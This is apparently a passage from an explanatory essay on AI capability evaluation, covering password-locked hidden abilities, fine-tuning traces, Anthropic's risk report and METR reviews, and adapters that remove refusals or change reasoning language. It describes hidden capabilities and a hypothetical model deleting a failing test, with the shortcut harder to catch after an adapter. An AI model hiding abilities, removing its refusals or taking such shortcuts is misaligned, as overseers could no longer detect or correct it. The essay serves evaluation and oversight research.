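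Any limit also applies only to certain people using certain methods. A hundred full-time testers can plausibly stand in for a few criminals, but not for all the researchers who might work on a model with public weights. As those researchers develop better ways to fine-tune models, the old limit stops being reliable. A company that keeps its model's weights private can repeat the tests and restrict access if necessary, but no company can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

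### How realistic planted abilities are

Confidence that a model lacks an ability when fine-tuning fails to elicit it comes largely from experiments with planted abilities, which may be easier to recover than natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may follow one simple rule, while a natural ability could stay hidden for more complicated reasons. They also trained their models to do the hidden task well, which probably made the ability easier to recover.

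They tested part of this concern on small models with 18 million weights, whose task was to apply a series of simple functions to a list of numbers. Models that had learned the password rule from the beginning needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that had learned the task first and the rule later, though still few overall.

Narrow fine-tuning also leaves traces in a model's hidden states that ordinary training doesn't. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models, each fine-tuned for a single purpose, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their hidden states at each of the first five tokens. They then scaled up this average difference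 and added it to the fine-tuned model's hidden states while it answered ordinary requests.

The answers came to resemble the training data. Training only on lists of numbers had given one model a preference for cats. When the researchers asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its answer included "a cozy cat coffee".

To test how informative the traces were, GPT-5, an OpenAI model, was given them and asked to work out what each model's training had been for. It identified the general purpose of 91% of the models when it had the traces and five test prompts, but only 39% when it had 50 prompts and no traces.

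Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. When every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always favouring baking. Removing this constant bias made three tested models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and two of them better at predicting ordinary text. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples greatly weakened the traces. With equal amounts of both, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning, although some models also learned their false facts less well.

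Broad training for conversation left little or no trace. A method that finds planted behaviour in a narrowly trained model may therefore fail on an ordinary one, and experiments with planted abilities may make elicitation look more reliable than it is. This is an argument by analogy, because none of the 33 models was password-locked. Gröger and colleagues also trained each adapter on a single task, so the constant push they measured inside the model may come partly from the narrow data as well as from how fine-tuning works.

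### A risk report that depends on limited ability

Wrongly believing that a model lacks an ability could have serious consequences. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe by acting on aims that their developers didn't intend (misalignment). Its argument starts with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which apparently means the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Anthropic lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

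In October, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. They took it on before Anthropic's announcement about independent evaluators and didn't have the level of access that the announcement describes. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. Reviewers who see only a report can look for gaps in its argument, but they can't test for an ability that the company's own tests missed.

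An argument based on limited ability becomes weaker as models improve, and it can fail without warning if evaluators overlook an ability. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in the report, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on it, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR couldn't establish a limit from the 38 tasks.

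METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread detailed instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR also considered the trend from earlier models and a little further evidence from Anthropic. The judgement is reasonable, but it rests on weaknesses that better prompting or fine-tuning might reduce, rather than on a test the model clearly failed.

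The margin for error may also be shrinking. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also for METR, that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

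### When a nudge matters for safety

Evaluators who look only for new abilities can miss changes that make a model more dangerous, such as the removal of refusals. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and succeeds at 60% of those it attempts, so 0.6% of harmful requests lead to harm. If an adapter makes the model attempt all of them without changing its skill, the share rises to 60%. Its score on ordinary maths or science problems, which it never refused, may not change. Such an adapter can also be easy to share, since a rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters takes up about 6 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

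A nudge can also change who can check how a model reached its answer. The Greek adapters were meant to let users who read only Greek follow the model's reasoning, but the same change would make it harder for a safety team that reads only English to check that reasoning.

Suppose a model works on 1,000 tasks and takes a harmful shortcut on ten of them, such as deleting a test that its code fails. Reviewers who read its reasoning catch eight of the shortcuts and miss two. An adapter then changes how the model writes its reasoning. The model solves as many tasks and takes as many shortcuts as before, but the reviewers now miss eight.

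The length of the reasoning doesn't show whether it has become easier to check. One Greek model wrote far shorter reasoning than its base model. It may have stopped repeating itself, which would help a reviewer, or it may have left out steps that a reviewer would need. Reasoning can also be easy to read but misleading, as when a model writes a correct answer that doesn't follow from its working. A change of style could make this more or less common without changing the number of correct answers.

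Evaluators can measure the effect on reviewers by collecting solutions from the original and adapted models that contain a known error or forbidden shortcut, then asking reviewers who don't know which model wrote them to find the problem. The reviewers should be the people or monitoring programs that will do the job in practice, because a Greek speaker and an English speaker would give opposite verdicts on an adapter that makes the model write in Greek. If the reviewers find fewer problems in the adapted model's work, the adapter has made the model harder to supervise, regardless of its accuracy.
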